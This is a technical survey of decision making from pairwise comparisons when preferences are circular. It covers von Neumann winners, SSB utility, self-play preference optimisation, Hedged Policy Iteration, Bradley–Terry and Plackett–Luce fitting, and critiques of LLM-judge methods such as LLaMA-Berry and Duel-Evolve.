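Suppose the judge prefers A to B with a margin of 0.1, B to C with a margin of 0.2, and C to A with a margin of 0.3. If a margin is a win probability minus one half, A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 80 percent. The von Neumann winner then plays A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. As a check, the table shows the sums for this mixture's average margin against each option.

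| Rival | From playing A | From playing B | From playing C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ · (−0.1) = −0.05 | ⅙ · 0.3 = 0.05 | 0 |
| B | ⅓ · 0.1 = 0.033 | 0 | ⅙ · (−0.2) = −0.033 | 0 |
| C | ⅓ · (−0.3) = −0.1 | ½ · 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A rival that also randomises gets an average of these totals, which is again 0. Equal odds would not work here, because B and C would each beat the mix by 0.033.

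When three options form a circle, the mix plays each with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the lowest probability although it has the biggest win. C beats A by so much that playing it one time in six offsets what the mix loses to A by playing B.

### Why such a mix always exists

Suppose two players each pick an option without seeing the other's choice, and each scores the margin of their own option over the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the players may randomise, one player can guarantee a certain average score and the other can prevent them from exceeding it. This score is 0 because the rules are the same for both players. Some random mix of options therefore has an average margin of at least 0 against every rival.

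If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner, since any mix that sometimes plays something else loses to it. Duplicating an option doesn't change the total probability that the von Neumann winner gives to the option and its copies. In the 5/9 circle, adding a copy of B made O-MCTS prefer A, but the von Neumann winner still plays B or its copy a third of the time. Dudík and colleagues consider this important because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

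Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as one option and run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, a method called Sparring. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for Sparring, but Dudík and colleagues get one by using a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the rewards. The algorithm's time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies, and a problem with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies.

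### Preferences over where a plan ends

A plan with random results leads to a probability distribution over end states. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory of 1982 extends preferences from single outcomes to such distributions. It starts from a number φ(x, y) for how strongly the agent prefers x to y, with φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), and averages it over both distributions:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y)

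If φ(x, y) is the utility of x minus the utility of y, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ(x, y) is 1 whenever x is better and −1 whenever it is worse, φ(p, q) is the probability that p gives the better outcome minus the probability that q does. Preferences given by φ may be circular over outcomes and over distributions.

*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applied the theory to MDPs with a fixed number of steps. Its double-oracle algorithm solves the game for a small set of policies, adds to the set the policy that does best against that solution, and repeats. The algorithm requires the transition probabilities and may have to store a very large number of policies.

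A year later Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, removed both requirements. They rely on the fact that finding the best reply to a fixed opponent is an ordinary planning problem. Once the learner knows how often the opponent reaches each end state, it can give every end state a score, namely its average margin over the opponent's. The best reply is the policy with the highest expected score. Their algorithm, SSB Q-learning, lets the learner's own past serve as the opponent:

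1. It scores the end states against a record of all the end states reached so far.
2. It uses Q-learning to look for the policy that does best on these scores, and plays an episode.
3. It adds the new end state to the record.

The record changes more slowly than the Q-values, so the learner can track the changing scores. In the worked example, if the record contains only A, the best reply is C for two episodes, after which B is equally good. In the long run, the shares of A, B and C approach 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

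One test was a simulated car race in which driving faster makes a crash more likely. Finishing was always better than crashing, and a faster finish was better than a slower one. SSB Q-learning competed against ordinary Q-learning agents that had a penalty of 10, 25 or 40 for a crash. SSB Q-learning won 48 percent of races against the agent with a penalty of 25 and lost 34 percent, but against the agent with a penalty of 10 it won 37 percent and lost 36 percent. Ordinary Q-learning with a well-chosen penalty would thus have worked about as well, but SSB Q-learning doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty. In another test, on a small grid with circular preferences over three end states, the strongest rival's average margin over SSB Q-learning fell well below 0.1.

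### Sticking to the mix

Randomising over whole plans removes the effect of the tree's shape. When the end states A, B and C formed an even circle, PB-MCTS chose C, A or B depending on which two shared the lower node. The von Neumann winner reaches each end state with probability 1/3 in all three trees. In the tree where C is available at the first move, it takes C a third of the time and otherwise continues to the lower node, where it picks A and B equally often.

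At the lower node, the agent must stick to the plan and pick B half the time, even though the judge prefers A to B. If it reconsidered there and always picked A, it would end up with A two thirds of the time and C one third, and a rival that always picked C would beat it. Parts of an optimal plan are therefore not always optimal on their own, so a planner cannot build the plan by solving one node at a time.

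Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, call an agent resolute if it commits to a plan from the start. They contrast it with an agent that works backward from its later choices, which they say can be a money pump. An agent used as a money pump starts with A and pays a little to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, so it ends up with A again and less money. An agent that looks only one trade ahead would do this. One that works backward would swap A for C but refuse to swap C for B, because it can foresee that this leads to A, which is worse than C.

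For a decision tree, in which every decision and chance event is a separate node, Gilbert and Spanjaard find the best randomised plan with a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The program's size is polynomial in the number of nodes. Finding the best plan without randomising is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Even the linear program quickly becomes slow as the tree grows, because it compares every end of the tree with every other. It took 2.8 seconds for trees of depth 10 and 74 seconds for trees of depth 12, which have 4,096 ends and about 17 million ordered pairs of ends.

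### Keeping the whole circle

Instead of randomising, a planner can look for all the policies that might reasonably count as best. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, aim for the Smith set, the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside it. The Smith set contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all three policies in a circle of three.

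The method uses an evolutionary search that draws a group of candidate policies, keeps the best few, and uses them to draw the next group. A racing algorithm compares rollouts of the candidates and stops testing a policy once it is clear whether that policy is among the best few. Since the candidates may beat each other in circles, the algorithm ranks them by how many others they beat, which always puts the Smith set on top. If three of ten candidates form the Smith set, each of them beats all seven candidates outside it, while each of those seven beats at most six others.

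The Smith set can rule out bad policies, but it doesn't determine which member to use, and when the members form a circle, each loses to another member. A von Neumann winner, which is a randomised policy that no other policy beats, can be used to choose among them. It gives no probability to policies outside the Smith set, because moving that probability to the members would produce a mix that beats the original. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that such a policy exists and credit the result to Kreweras in 1961, but their search does not compute it.

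### Learning by self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, solve the game by training a single policy against itself instead of the usual two opponents. One policy is enough because the game is symmetric, so two players that started with the same policy and learned by the same rule would stay identical. In the algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), the agent plays an episode and the judge compares it with the last 10 to 100 episodes. The average verdict becomes the episode's reward, which SPO divides equally among the episode's steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method then updates the policy.

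In a test with three options and three groups of voters whose combined preferences were circular, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly. A learner that fitted a reward to the comparisons usually learned to always choose one option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot lost if the direction it finished in was just behind its rival's around a circle, so no direction was best. During training, the robot's final positions swept out full circles.

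That is an average over training, and the guarantee covers only the average. At any one time the current policy may favour one direction, and the practical version of SPO returns the best single policy from training, which may not be close to the mix. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a later paper in this line of work, aims for a regularised version of the von Neumann winner.

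### Markov decision contests

SPO judges whole episodes, so its theory allows policies that depend on everything that has happened so far. Such policies are impractical to store when episodes are long. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by having the judge compare individual state-action pairs. Their Markov decision contest has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but replaces the reward with a preference margin M((s, a), (s′, a′)) for taking action a in state s over taking a′ in s′.

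A policy's occupancy measure x(s, a) is the share of time it spends taking a in s in the long run. The average margin of one policy over another is

Σ x(s, a) · x′(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of moments. This is the margin the judge would give on average when comparing a random moment from each of two endless runs. A policy is optimal if its average margin is at least 0 against every other policy.

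The theory requires that each deterministic policy settle into one set of states that it keeps revisiting. A game that ends in a permanent win or loss can violate this requirement, but giving every state a small chance of restarting the game fixes this.

The result of the contest depends only on each policy's occupancy measure, so the agent doesn't need to remember the past. For example, in a problem with one state, a policy that alternates between A and B plays each half the time. So does a policy that flips a coin at every step, so the two do equally well in the contest. In general, if a history-dependent policy has occupancy measure x, the stationary policy that takes a in s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′) has the same occupancy measure. By the minimax theorem, one of these stationary randomised policies is then optimal. However, a judge who cares about the order of events can't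 express that preference unless the states record the order.

### A linear program over time shares

Occupancy measures also make the game small enough to solve exactly. For |S| states and |A| actions, Colaço Carr and colleagues use the |S||A| time shares as unknowns, rather than treating each of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies as an option.

1. The shares must be at least 0 and add up to 1. For every state, the share of time spent there must equal the share of moves that lead there.
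2. For fixed shares x, finding the strongest rival is an ordinary planning problem, which is a linear program. It minimises the average margin of x over the rival.
3. Every linear program that minimises has a dual that maximises and has the same optimal value. Here the dual maximises κ, the average margin that x is sure to achieve, and adds one auxiliary unknown per state.
4. Choosing the best x also means maximising κ, so a single program can do both. The highest possible κ is 0, and the policy follows from the shares.

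With ten states and four actions, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies, but the program has only 51 unknowns and 91 constraints. With one state and the actions A, B and C of the worked example, the program's solution is again 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

Colaço Carr and colleagues write that nobody had yet shown how hard such problems are to solve exactly, but Gilbert and Spanjaard had done so for decision trees nine years earlier. The newer result goes further because runs can return to the same state and the size of the program depends on the number of states instead of the number of paths.

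Large problems are still infeasible because the program needs a margin for every pair of states. Even the solvable positions of the 8-puzzle form more than 16 billion pairs.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, the same paper proposes Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI), which improves a policy step by step.

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions in every state.
2. Compute the current policy's occupancy measure and add it to a running average.
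3. Score each state-action pair by its average margin over the current policy's own moments. Let Q(s, a) be the expected sum of these scores from taking a in s and then following the policy.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is the learning rate, and rescale so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Return to step 2.
5. After K rounds, return the policy whose time shares match the running average.

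In the worked example, A scores −0.067 in the first round, and B and C score 0.033 each, so B and C become more likely. As C becomes more likely, B does better, then A, then C again. The current policy keeps cycling through the three, which is why HPI returns the average.

The strongest rival beats the returned policy by an average margin of at most

4 · M_max · τ · √(ln |A| / K),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ measures how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. (The proof also excludes policies that visit states in a fixed rhythm.) Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. For the worked example, with τ = 1, guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.01 takes about 15,800. The number of states does not appear in the formula, but a larger problem may have a larger τ.

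### Thirteen control tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested neural-network versions of HPI on 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds per task. In 11 tasks, the margin was the difference between two ordinary rewards, so preferences were transitive. The other two had circular preferences. In one, a robot arm had to trace a circle. In the other, which used a two-legged walker, height beat speed, speed beat stability and stability beat height, so the best policy spends a third of the time on each.

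The rival was SPO, which the paper abbreviates as SPPO. The measure was the area under the learning curve, which rewards learning quickly as well as ending up with a good policy. The paper's summary is that the 95 percent confidence interval for HPI either exceeded SPO's or overlapped with it in 12 of the 13 tasks, and that the same was true of HPI-Clip, a variant that limits the size of each policy change. But this could be true even if the algorithms were equally good in all 13. The results for individual tasks are more informative:

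| | Interval above SPO's | Intervals overlap | Interval below SPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI-Clip, transitive tasks | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip, circular tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| HPI, transitive tasks | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI, circular tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |

HPI-Clip therefore did clearly better than SPO in nine tasks, and HPI did so in eight, which is still good evidence that both learn faster than SPO. The results were similar when the algorithms used preference models trained on 100,000 comparisons per task.

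HPI's advantage over SPO probably comes mostly from more detailed feedback and has little to do with circular preferences. SPO gets one verdict per episode and spreads it over as many as 2,048 steps, while HPI gets a margin for every step. When Colaço Carr and colleagues averaged the margins over more and more steps, HPI-Clip's performance fell toward SPO's in most tasks. A judge who can only compare whole episodes could not provide a margin for every step.

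The evidence on circular preferences comes from only two tasks, where the measure is less reliable. The researchers estimated how badly a policy could lose by training a rival against it. If training missed the strongest rival, the policy looked better than it was. They also checked the robots' movements, which became more circular in one task and more evenly divided in the other.

### When a mix is the wrong answer

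The von Neumann winner's guarantee holds on average over many draws, but a doctor with one patient has to give one treatment, and whichever option the draw selects, the judge would have preferred another. Gilbert and Spanjaard concede that a decision maker may refuse to randomise. In that case, they choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In the worked example this is B, which loses only to A, by 0.1.

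Randomising makes more sense when the decision recurs. If preferences are circular because groups disagree, randomising gives each group the outcome it prefers some of the time, which is Swamy and colleagues' argument for it. In a Markov decision contest, the mixing can even happen within a single run, as with the walker that divides its time among three features.

Circular preferences can also come from mistakes. Suppose the true order from best to worst is A, B, C, but the judge always wrongly prefers C to A. With equal margins, the von Neumann winner changes from always playing A to playing each option a third of the time, including C. Correcting the judge would be better than randomising.

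Purely random errors are less of a problem because they don't change the von Neumann winner. If each verdict is wrong with probability ε, every margin shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. But smaller margins are harder to learn from. When Swamy and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, SPO did about as well as a learner with a fitted reward in some tasks and noticeably worse in others, probably because fitting a reward averages out some of the noise.

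Win rates can only partly distinguish these cases. In the worked example, they add up to 2.1 around the circle, which is more than a judge with changing but transitive preferences could produce. The judge's preferences must therefore be circular, but they could reflect either a considered view or a consistent mistake.

Another objection is that margins bring back the numbers that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Given only the winner of each pair in the worked example, the planner would play A, B and C equally often. The margins also need to be accurate, because raising A's margin over B from 0.1 to 0.2 increases C's probability from 17 to 29 percent. Estimating each pair's win rate to within 0.05 takes nearly 400 duels.

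A planner can do without preference strengths by counting every win as 1 and every loss as −1, as Gilbert and colleagues did in their experiments. This guarantees that no rival policy gives the better outcome more often than the worse one. But it again ignores the size of wins and losses, so the von Neumann winner would always take Yu's gamble, which usually wins a little but loses on average. It would never take the gamble if the margins were equal to the differences in payoff.

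### Could a tree search find the mix?

Neither PB-MCTS nor O-MCTS computes a von Neumann winner, and the methods above that do don't use Monte Carlo tree search. Replacing RUCB with an algorithm that finds the von Neumann winner at each node would not be enough to find the best overall plan. At a lower node that offers only A and B, the algorithm would always choose A, because A beats B, but the best plan may need both.

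SSB Q-learning and SPO suggest a different design. The search could keep a record of end states from earlier rollouts, have the judge compare each new end state with a sample of them, and pass the average verdict up the tree as an ordinary reward. Each iteration would follow one path, so the tree would not double at every level. But the rewards would change as the record changed, so UCT's usual guarantees would not apply. The agent would also have to follow the average of the search's choices instead of the most visited move.

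It would also have to keep following the mix it found at the root. Tree-search agents normally start a new search before every move, so at the lower node they would consider only A and B and always choose A.

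## When is it better to turn comparisons into scores?

A planner can avoid working with circular preferences directly by fitting one score per option to the comparisons and then searching as if a designer had supplied the scores. This works well when preferences are nearly transitive and comparisons are scarce, because each comparison then helps to estimate every option's score. It works badly when circular preferences matter, because no set of scores can represent them.

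### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a score θ(i) and sets its chance of beating j to

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ(i) − θ(j))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 raises an option's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Only the differences between scores matter, so one score can be set to 0. The standard way to fit the scores is to choose the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable. At those scores, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

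Suppose we compare each pair of three options, A, B and C, ten times. A is preferred to B seven times and to C nine times, and B is preferred to C six times. The fitted scores are 1.73 for A, 0.62 for B and 0 for C.

| | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| A beats C | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A has 16 wins in the data, and its expected total under the fit is also 7.5 + 8.5 = 16. With three options and the same number of duels for each pair, the fit can only shift the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount, here 0.05, because any other change would alter some option's total wins.

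An option that has won all its comparisons would get an infinite score. Programs prevent this by adding a penalty for scores far from 0, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand that the scores follow a normal distribution. If that distribution has a variance of 1 and two new options are compared once, the winner has a predicted 66 percent chance of winning if they are compared again.

### What happens to a circle

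In the circle from the previous section, A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and C beats A 80 percent. With equal numbers of duels, the fit lowers each rate by 20 percentage points, to 40, 50 and 60 percent. A gets a score of 0, and B and C both get 0.41.

The fit therefore predicts that B usually beats A, although A usually beats B. It also gives B and C the same score, although B beats C 70 percent of the time and the von Neumann winner gives C the lowest probability. If each option always beats the next in the circle, all three get the same score and every prediction is 50 percent, just as if the options were identical.

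The result also depends on which pairs the planner compares most. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, but the planner has compared A and B 30 times and each of the other pairs only ten times. The fit now ranks A first, C second and B last. It gives A a 65 percent chance of beating C, even though C won all ten of their comparisons. If the planner had compared C and A 30 times instead, C would have come first. Dueling bandit algorithms deliberately compare some pairs more often than others, so a ranking fitted to their data can reflect how they explored.

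Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain this in general. They prove that the standard fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates, where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. (Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

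They also give the condition under which the model fits exactly. For three options, the odds around the circle must multiply to 1. In the 60–70–80 circle, the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, which multiply to 14. The condition always holds if the winners and losers in the data come from two independent sources, such as a random correct solution paired with a random incorrect one. A designer who builds training data this way can therefore rely on the model, but can't tell from the data whether a judge who compared the solutions freely would have circular preferences.

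### What the planner gains

Ten actions have 45 pairwise win rates but only nine independent score differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C, so the planner can estimate A's chance of beating C from the results of the other two pairs.

Scores also allow ordinary tree search, with one rollout per iteration and a single number to pass back up the tree. A planner that fits a separate score for each state still needs a few comparisons for each new state. Training a function to compute scores from a state's features, as Tesauro did for backgammon, removes the need for these comparisons, which is a large advantage when the judge is a person.

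The comparisons must still connect the options. If the judge has compared the states after *jump* only with each other, and likewise the states after *stand still*, the scores can't be compared across the two groups. One pair that links the groups is enough in principle, but any error in that pair then affects every comparison between the groups. If the two linking states have each won five of ten duels against each other, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 78 percent.

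Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks to score 16 items and tested how the connectivity of the comparisons affected accuracy. Poorly connected comparisons reliably led to low accuracy, but well-connected ones did not always lead to high accuracy. Choosing pairs to improve connectivity helped when the true scores were far apart, but made no difference when they were close together, because small errors could still reverse the order.

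### The size of a score

A fitted score measures how reliably the judge prefers an option, not how much better the option is. Suppose a judge of medical outcomes always prefers *healthy* to *unchanged* and *unchanged* to *dead*, and compares each pair equally often. The fitted score for *unchanged* is then exactly halfway between the other two. If a treatment either cures or kills, a planner that averages these scores will choose it whenever the chance of a cure is above one half, just like a planner that counts wins.

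If the judge sometimes made mistakes, the scores would be spaced differently, but the spacing would depend on which outcomes the judge confuses. So when moves have random results, the planner's averages depend on score differences that nobody chose.

### A model that keeps the circles

A statistical model can use evidence about some pairs to estimate preferences between others without assuming a ranking. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, model the table of log-odds for all pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, each entry is the difference between two scores. Lee and Chen require only that a few simple patterns, which may include both a ranking and a circular preference, account for most of the table. They enforce this by limiting the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and use held-out data to choose the limit.

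They compared the two models on professional matches in tennis and in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players choose between kinds of army unit.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met at least once | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Results predicted correctly, new model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Results predicted correctly, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

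For StarCraft II, the new model's estimates violated stochastic transitivity in 70 percent of all groups of three players. A group counts as a violation if, for example, a third player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker, so the 70 percent is not the share of circles. The tennis result suggests that when there are hardly any circles, a model that allows for them does only slightly worse than the simpler model.

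More data does not fix a model that is wrong in this way. In simulations with many circular patterns, the Bradley–Terry model's error stayed about the same as the number of players rose from 500 to 2,000, while the new model's error fell.

The method is more useful for a search that keeps hundreds of candidates in one pool than for a tree node with a few actions. Four actions give only six pairs, so there is little structure to share, and with three actions every possible table already consists of a single pattern. The method also produces a table instead of a score, so the planner still needs a rule for choosing, such as the average win rate or the von Neumann winner. Still, the experiment suggests that any planner could hold back some of the judge's verdicts and use Bradley–Terry scores only if they predict these verdicts about as well as a model that allows circular preferences.

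### Fitting scores to rankings inside the tree

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Each option has a weight, and the chance that it comes first is its share of the total weight. The model fills each later place from the remaining options in the same way. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 · 2/3 = 1/3. With two options, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry, with e^θ as the weight.

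Mohr and colleagues use this model to choose actions in their single-player tree search. At each node, the search does the following.

1. It stores the numerical result of every rollout that has gone through each action.
2. It draws 100 stored results at random for each action and ranks the actions by their averages. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 rankings.
3. It fits Plackett–Luce weights to the rankings.
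4. It raises each weight to a power γ and picks an action at random in proportion to the result.

γ starts at 0, so all actions are equally likely at first. It rises during the search and may exceed 1. With γ = 2, actions with weights of 3, 2 and 1 have probabilities of 64, 29 and 7 percent. Each iteration follows one path and plays one rollout.

Mohr and colleagues rank the actions because the results below a node improve as the search learns, so earlier results poorly predict later ones. They argue that it is safer to infer the order of the actions from such data than to infer their values.

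They tested ten algorithms on route planning, job scheduling and SameGame, with three problem sizes each and 100 problems per size. When it ranked actions by average, their algorithm had the best or joint-best mean result in eight of the nine settings. On routes with 50 stops, its costs were on average 15 percent above the lowest known, compared with 25 percent for the best rival and 75 percent for UCT. Its leads in job scheduling were much smaller.

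These results do not show that rankings were the reason. The algorithm also estimates how many rollouts the time limit allows and schedules its exploration accordingly, which UCT does not do. It also did not plan from comparisons alone, since the averages in step 2 require numbers. Mohr and colleagues note that the method could work with ordinal results. The version that ranks actions by their best result needs only an order, but that version did much worse on routes.

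### LLaMA-Berry and its completed table

LLaMA-Berry, a 2024 mathematics planner by Zhang and colleagues, gets its scores from ranks instead of a fitted model. It fills in missing comparisons by transitivity, then ranks the solutions. A solution's rank makes up 90 percent of its score, and its results against its own rewrites make up the other 10 percent.

Completing the table turns circular preferences into a tie. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the rule adds the three reverse wins, so each solution beats both of the others.

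The printed pseudocode overwrites the old verdict instead of adding a second one, so the circular preference becomes a ranking that depends on which solution the program lists first. If A comes first, the ranking is C, A, B. If B comes first, it is A, B, C, and if C comes first, it is B, C, A.

Completing the table can help only if verdicts are missing. If the judge has compared every pair and the verdicts contain no circle, the table is already transitive and completing it changes nothing. If there is a circle, completing the table makes the ranking worse. In the earlier example, where the judge wrongly put the worst of 16 solutions above the best, it ties all 16. Plain win counts would tie only the best solution with the second best, and the worst with the second worst. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the same order as the win counts, because each pair is compared exactly once.

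The reported gains are also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues' main table compares the answers their judge selected to majority votes among eight answers from the base model. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the search scored 47.2 percent with eight rollouts and the majority vote scored 24.8 percent. For three other tests, with a slightly older base model, they report results for both ways of choosing the final answer.

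| Method | Final answer chosen by | GSM8K | GSMHard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 independent answers | Majority | 84.7% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| rStar, another tree search, 32 rollouts | Majority | 88.7% | 33.4% | 38.3% |
| LLaMA-Berry, 16 rollouts | Majority | 88.1% | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| LLaMA-Berry, 16 rollouts | Judge | 96.4% | 41.1% | 63.8% |

When both methods choose answers by majority vote, LLaMA-Berry performs about as well as rStar with half as many rollouts. Most of its apparent lead comes from using the judge to select answers.

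Zhang and colleagues' judge-selected score may not measure how well the judge chooses. They define it as the result of the judge's choice among the solutions, but they also describe it as a "solved rate", the share of problems that have a correct solution. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, the base model scored 30.4 percent alone and 92.4 percent with 16 rollouts, although the judge had trained only on mathematics. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99 percent of the time, so the 92.4 percent looks more like the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct.

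### Duel-Evolve

Zhang and colleagues trained the LLaMA-Berry judge on nearly 7.8 million comparisons, which they built from existing labels of correct and incorrect work. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language model to write and judge answers, without any such training. The method keeps a growing pool of answers to one problem and repeats three steps.

1. *Update.* It fits Bradley–Terry scores to all verdicts so far and estimates how uncertain each score is.
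2. *Evaluate.* It draws a random value for each score, with a spread that matches the uncertainty, and has the judge compare the answers with the highest draws.
3. *Evolve.* It chooses a few parent answers, partly by the same kind of draw and partly because they are new and still uncertain. The language model sees the parents with their scores and writes improved answers.

The second step adapts Double Thompson Sampling, but it draws one score per answer instead of one win rate per pair. If two answers have scores of 1.0 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the second answer's drawn score is higher 24 percent of the time. The search stops comparing an answer once an optimistic estimate of its score is below a pessimistic estimate of the best answer's score. At the end, it returns the answer with the highest score.

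This is an evolutionary search over whole answers rather than a tree search, but it also uses fitted scores to decide where to look next.

Karlekar and colleagues tested it on 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and on 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using a 27-billion-parameter model. The baselines included step-by-step answers with and without solved examples, and majority voting. Best-of-N drew independent answers and chose among them using the same pairwise comparisons and Bradley–Terry fit. Feedback Descent kept one current answer and replaced it whenever a new one won a comparison. GEPA improved the model's instructions using correct answers or test results.

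Duel-Evolve reached 94 percent accuracy on MathBench. Its lead over the best baseline is 20 percentage points in the abstract and 22 in the results section. Accuracy rose from 57 to 90 percent in the first ten generations. On LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve solved 37.4 percent of the problems, over 12 points more than Feedback Descent and GEPA. With 99 problems, the standard error of that score is about 5 points.

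The large gain on MathBench probably came from rewriting good answers, producing more of them, or both. It did not come from choosing by duels alone, because best-of-N did about as well as majority voting there. Karlekar and colleagues don't say how many answers they sampled for best-of-N.

Duel-Evolve also doesn't report the total number of model calls. On MathBench, it wrote 12 new answers per generation for 150 generations, or 1,800 per question. On LiveCodeBench, it wrote 40 per generation for 200 generations, or 8,000 per problem before removing duplicate programs. Each duel also required two calls to the judge. Feedback Descent proposes one answer per round, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of generations gives Duel-Evolve far more computation. The results are good evidence that a model can improve its answers by comparing them, but weak evidence that Duel-Evolve uses computation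 better than competing methods.

The LiveCodeBench judge also received each program's results on a few public test cases, which provided information about quality beyond the program's text.

### Circular verdicts from language models

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Karlekar and colleagues report how often their judge's verdicts were circular. Random inconsistency alone can produce many circles. Suppose a judge's usual verdicts put three answers in a consistent order, but each verdict goes against the usual one with probability ε. The three verdicts form a circle with probability ε(1 − ε). At the 13.6 percent rate that Yagubyan measured for closely matched answers, about 12 percent of groups of three would be circular.

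Sixteen answers form 560 groups of three, so a complete table of such verdicts would contain about 66 circular preferences among three answers. Applying transitivity to the table would usually tie all or nearly all the answers.

Repeating each comparison makes this kind of circle less common. If the planner takes the majority of three independent verdicts on each pair, the share of circular groups falls from 12 to about 5 percent, but the planner needs three times as many comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit needs no special treatment for these circles, because they result from random errors, which the model already accounts for.

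A judge's sensitivity to the order of the answers can also cause circles. If the order were random, a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three. Repeating the question in the same order wouldn't help. Karlekar and colleagues ask for each verdict twice, swapping the answers the second time, and keep it only if the same answer wins both times.

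Discarding verdicts that change with the order of the answers makes close answers look further apart than they are. Suppose A and B are compared in both orders 100 times. A wins both comparisons in 15 cases, B wins both in 5, and the verdict changes with the order in the remaining 80. The fit then uses 15 wins for A and 5 for B, a win rate of 75 percent for A. Counting each changed verdict as a tie would give 55 percent. A ranks above B either way, but discarding the changed verdicts makes the search give that ranking too much weight too early. Karlekar and colleagues do not test the method without this filter, so the filter's contribution to the results is unknown.

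Circles can also reflect how the judge weighs different qualities, and then neither repetition nor swapping removes them. Duel-Evolve can't detect such a circle because its estimate of uncertainty depends on the number of comparisons and the fitted win rates, not on how badly the model fits the data. If three answers formed a perfect circle and each pair had 100 duels, then with a prior variance of 1 it would give all three the same score with a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the search would treat them as equally good with high confidence.

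A judge without circular preferences can still be wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer, for example, is transitive but biased. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies such systematic biases, and fitting scores to the verdicts doesn't correct them.

### When numbers are already available

Some systems turn scores into comparisons and then back into scores. For example, a planner may estimate how often each possible next step in a proof leads to success, but train its scoring function only on which of two steps did better. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study when this helps by comparing two ways of fitting a function f to numerical rewards r for actions a in contexts x.

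- *Value regression* is pointwise. It makes f(x, a) as close as possible to r.
- *Value difference regression* is pairwise. It makes f(x, a) − f(x, a′) as close as possible to r − r′, for two actions in the same context.

The pairwise method cancels out anything that affects all actions in a context equally. Suppose careful steps succeed 90 percent of the time on an easy problem and 30 percent on a hard one, while careless steps succeed 70 and 10 percent of the time. Careful steps are 20 points better on both problems. If the data contain one careful and nine careless steps on the easy problem, and nine careful and one careless on the hard one, the average success rate is 36 percent for careful steps and 64 percent for careless ones. A pointwise fit whose only input is whether a step was careful will therefore rate careless steps 28 points higher. The pairwise fit compares steps within each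 problem, so it correctly rates careful steps 20 points higher.

Lee and colleagues formalise this by writing the true reward as f(x, a) + b(x), where b(x) is the part shared by all actions in context x. If the model can't represent b(x), the error bound for the pointwise method contains a term that does not go away with more data, while the pairwise bound has no such term.

The pairwise method can have higher variance. It learns only from differences between actions in the same context, so it learns slowly if the data rarely contain both a good and a bad action for a given context. For linear models, neither method is always better.

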